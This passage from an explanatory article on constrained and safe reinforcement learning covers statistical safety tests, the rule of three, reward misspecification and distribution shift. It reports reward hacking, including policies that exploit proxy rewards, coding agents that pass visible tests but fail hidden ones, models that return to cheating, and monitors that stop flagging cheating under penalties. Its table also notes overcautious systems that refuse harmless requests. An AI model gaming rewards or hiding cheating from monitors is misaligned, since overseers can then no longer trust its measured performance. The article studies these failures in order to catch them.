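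The researchers trained models 30 times with δ set to 10%, and none broke the limit on a large separate data set. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

### How many clean trials are enough

The t-test breaks down for rare harms. If a test contains no violations, every cost is the same, so s is 0 and the calculated upper limit equals the average, as if a violation were impossible. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, it is better to work from the count. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

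(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Supporting the earlier example's tolerance of one accident in 10,000 runs would require about 30,000 clean runs. A single violation raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so a test that allows one violation would need about 47,000 runs. By the same rule, HC-RLHF's 30 clean runs support a failure rate below about 10%, just enough for the promised δ.

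Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result doesn't show a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the robot's 3,000 clean trips were in snow, the upper limit for snow is 3%.

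The trials also have to be independent. A hundred responses to each of 30 prompts make 3,000 responses, but if the model tends to treat each prompt the same way every time, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials.

Reusing a test weakens it too. Suppose a designer has 20 candidate policies that all break the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing on its own test data by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe a common form of this mistake in *Conformal Policy Control*. A designer estimates every candidate's risk and picks the boldest one that looks safe, which favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate.

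Their own method starts from a policy the designer already knows is safe and uses data recorded under that policy to estimate the risk of less cautious ones. If the old policy takes the fast road on 10% of trips and a new one would take it on 50%, each recorded trip on the fast road counts five times. The method moves gradually from the old policy towards the new one and stops before the estimated risk plus a margin for error exceeds the designer's limit. Its guarantee covers the average risk over possible data sets, so it is weaker than a Seldonian guarantee that any one returned policy is probably within the limit.

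### Comparing the measured cost with the harm

A good result on new data shows only that the measured cost is low. Suppose the delivery robot's cost is measured by an impact sensor on its front bumper. Training could lower this cost by making the robot reverse through tight gaps, so that it scrapes its rear instead. The sensor would record fewer impacts on both old and new streets, but the repair bills would not fall.

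The designer can catch this by comparing the cost with a measure that training never used, such as the repair bills. For a language model, people can read a random sample of the responses that the cost model rated safe. Reading only the responses it flagged would reveal false alarms but not missed harms. Missed harms also weaken the bound given by the rule of three. If the detector catches only half of all violations, 3,000 trials without an alarm support a violation rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

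HC-RLHF's safety test can't detect this kind of failure, because it uses the same cost model as training. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's responses to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF's response was rated more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. This evidence of an improvement is more independent than the safety test, though a gap of this size could be due to chance.

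Penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to hide it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports monitors that stopped flagging known cheating after training penalised what they detected.

The independent measure also helps in deciding when to stop training. Overoptimisation can lower true quality before the measured score levels off, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends basing the decision on evidence of quality that training cannot influence.

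A designer who finds a loophole can retrain the reward model on examples of it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this for clinical counselling and creative writing, but the language model still exploited the reward. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data, which was 78.5% before and 78.6% after. It worked better to look for new forms of gaming throughout training and add a penalty for each. This approach allowed longer training and produced better responses, but it can only respond to gaming that has already begun.

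### Stronger models and longer training

A balance that works for one system may fail for a more capable one. Suppose the delivery robot has a penalty weight of 3 and takes the slow road because it scores higher, at 3.5. Engineers then make the robot faster, which raises the reward for the fast road but leaves the risk of a wreck unchanged. The robot stays on the slow road until that reward passes 15.5. At a reward of 16, the fast road scores 16 − 3 × 4 = 4, and the robot switches. Its chance of a wreck jumps from 0.5% to 4%, although the weight is the same and the robot improved gradually. A limit of 0.5 on mean cost would have kept it on the slow road.

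*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of such effects. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for an Atari game and for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, then trained policies of very different sizes on them. With five of the rewards, larger models did worse on the true goal, and with four of those five the decline was abrupt.

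Only four of the nine rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights. The other five measured the wrong thing or left something out. One of the four penalised lane changes too lightly and led to an abrupt change as models grew. The other three did not, but in the Atari game, where the penalty for jerky movement was too low, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

In one of them, the reward was the average speed of all cars near a motorway junction, but the true goal was short journeys. Smaller models let a car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road. If 20 cars on the motorway then speed up from 10 to 11 metres per second, the average over all 21 cars rises from 10 to about 10.5, even though the stopped car never arrives.

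Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted model. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so differing from the trusted model was not a reliable sign of a bad policy.

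Two more recent studies of language models found less gaming in more capable models. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests. Strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their visible and hidden scores were closer together. Even the strongest models still scored lower on the hidden tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less gaming in larger models, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a gaming rate of 11.9% under the study's best conditions.

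Other results point the opposite way. In one environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), gaming appeared only in models above a certain size. More reinforcement learning may also increase gaming, separately from size. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares related models that differ in their later training. For one such pair, the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports the benchmark's exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. The review treats this as suggestive evidence about a single model family, and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from rates from different tests.

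Longer training can also bring back a problem that seemed to have gone. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that solved problems honestly for a while and then returned to cheating. One of two models stayed honest when the problems were easier. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count at each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. A constraint that makes honest success rare could plausibly have the same effect.

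The designer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will be either safer or more dangerous under the same objective, so it makes sense to repeat the tests for every new model and at several points during training, including some well beyond the planned end. The tests are still needed after the designer closes a loophole, because models that learn one form of gaming can carry it over to new tasks, according to research reviewed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

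### Small changes to the settings

The designer should also retrain with slightly different settings and check whether the behaviour changes abruptly. The delivery robot from the earlier section switches to the fast road when the weight in its objective drops from 1.5 to 1.4. With a weight of 4, a 10% change in either direction makes no difference. Since weights are rarely accurate to within 10%, 4 is much safer than 1.5, even though the robot initially behaves the same way with either.

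A small change in a limit or risk level can also switch the robot's route. If the robot must stick to a single route, lowering the limit on mean cost from 2 to 1.9 rules out the alley, so the robot takes the slow road. If it can mix the fast and slow roads, the same change only lowers the share of trips on the fast road from 43% to 40%. The route with the lowest CVaR changes at a risk level α of 25%.

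Training is partly random, so the designer should run each setting several times to tell a real jump from ordinary variation. In the HC-RLHF experiments, Safe RLHF met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed the stricter limits of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Chittepu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how reliably either method would meet a given limit.

If behaviour jumps, the designer can move the setting away from the threshold. If no setting gives an acceptable result, the objective may need a different form, as it did in the problem that no fixed weight could solve.

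### Changed conditions

All the statistical guarantees above assume that the test data resemble the data the system will receive in use. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee may fail if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. Prinster and colleagues' method corrects for changes in the policy's behaviour but not in its environment.

An unchanged policy can start to break its limit when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful response to 0.02% of ordinary prompts and 5% of hostile ones, and the limit is 0.1% overall. If 1% of prompts are hostile, the overall rate is about 0.07%, which is within the limit. If the hostile share rises to 10%, the rate is about 0.52%, more than five times the limit. A designer who measures the two rates separately can work out in advance what share of hostile prompts would bring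 the system to its limit, which here is about 1.6%.

To test under changed conditions, the designer has to choose changes that are likely to matter, such as ice or a heavier load for the robot. For a chatbot, the designer can use harmful prompts from a different source, as Chittepu and colleagues did when they tested their dominance method on HarmBench. The designer should look at the results for each condition separately, because an average could hide a failure in one. These tests can't cover changes that nobody thought of, so the designer still needs to measure cost and harm after release and keep an earlier, safer policy to return to.

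### From symptom to remedy

The pattern of reward and cost often suggests what to change first. An average cost exactly at the limit may be normal, even though it looks suspicious. Chittepu and colleagues show that, for language models with a KL penalty, the best policy's average cost equals the limit exactly whenever the best multiplier is above zero. The limit therefore includes a safety margin only if the designer builds one in.

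| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing, or refuses harmless requests | The penalty is too high for the system's current skill, or no useful policy meets the limit | Work out what accident rate the penalty implies. If that rate is right, start training with a lower penalty and raise it gradually. If a multiplier keeps growing, check whether the limit is achievable |
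| The system ignores the constraint | The weight is too low, the multiplier rises too slowly, or the cost misses the harm | Check that the cost registers known violations, then raise the weight or the multiplier's step size |
| The cost always sits at the limit | Extra cost still brings extra reward, so the best policy uses all that the limit allows | Set the limit below the level that is truly unacceptable |
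| Reward and cost keep swinging up and down | The multiplier responds too late, or to noisy estimates of cost | Damp the multiplier and estimate the cost from larger samples |
| The average is good but the worst cases are bad | The objective covers only the mean, so many good results offset a few disasters | Limit CVaR or the chance of severe harm, and test rare conditions separately |
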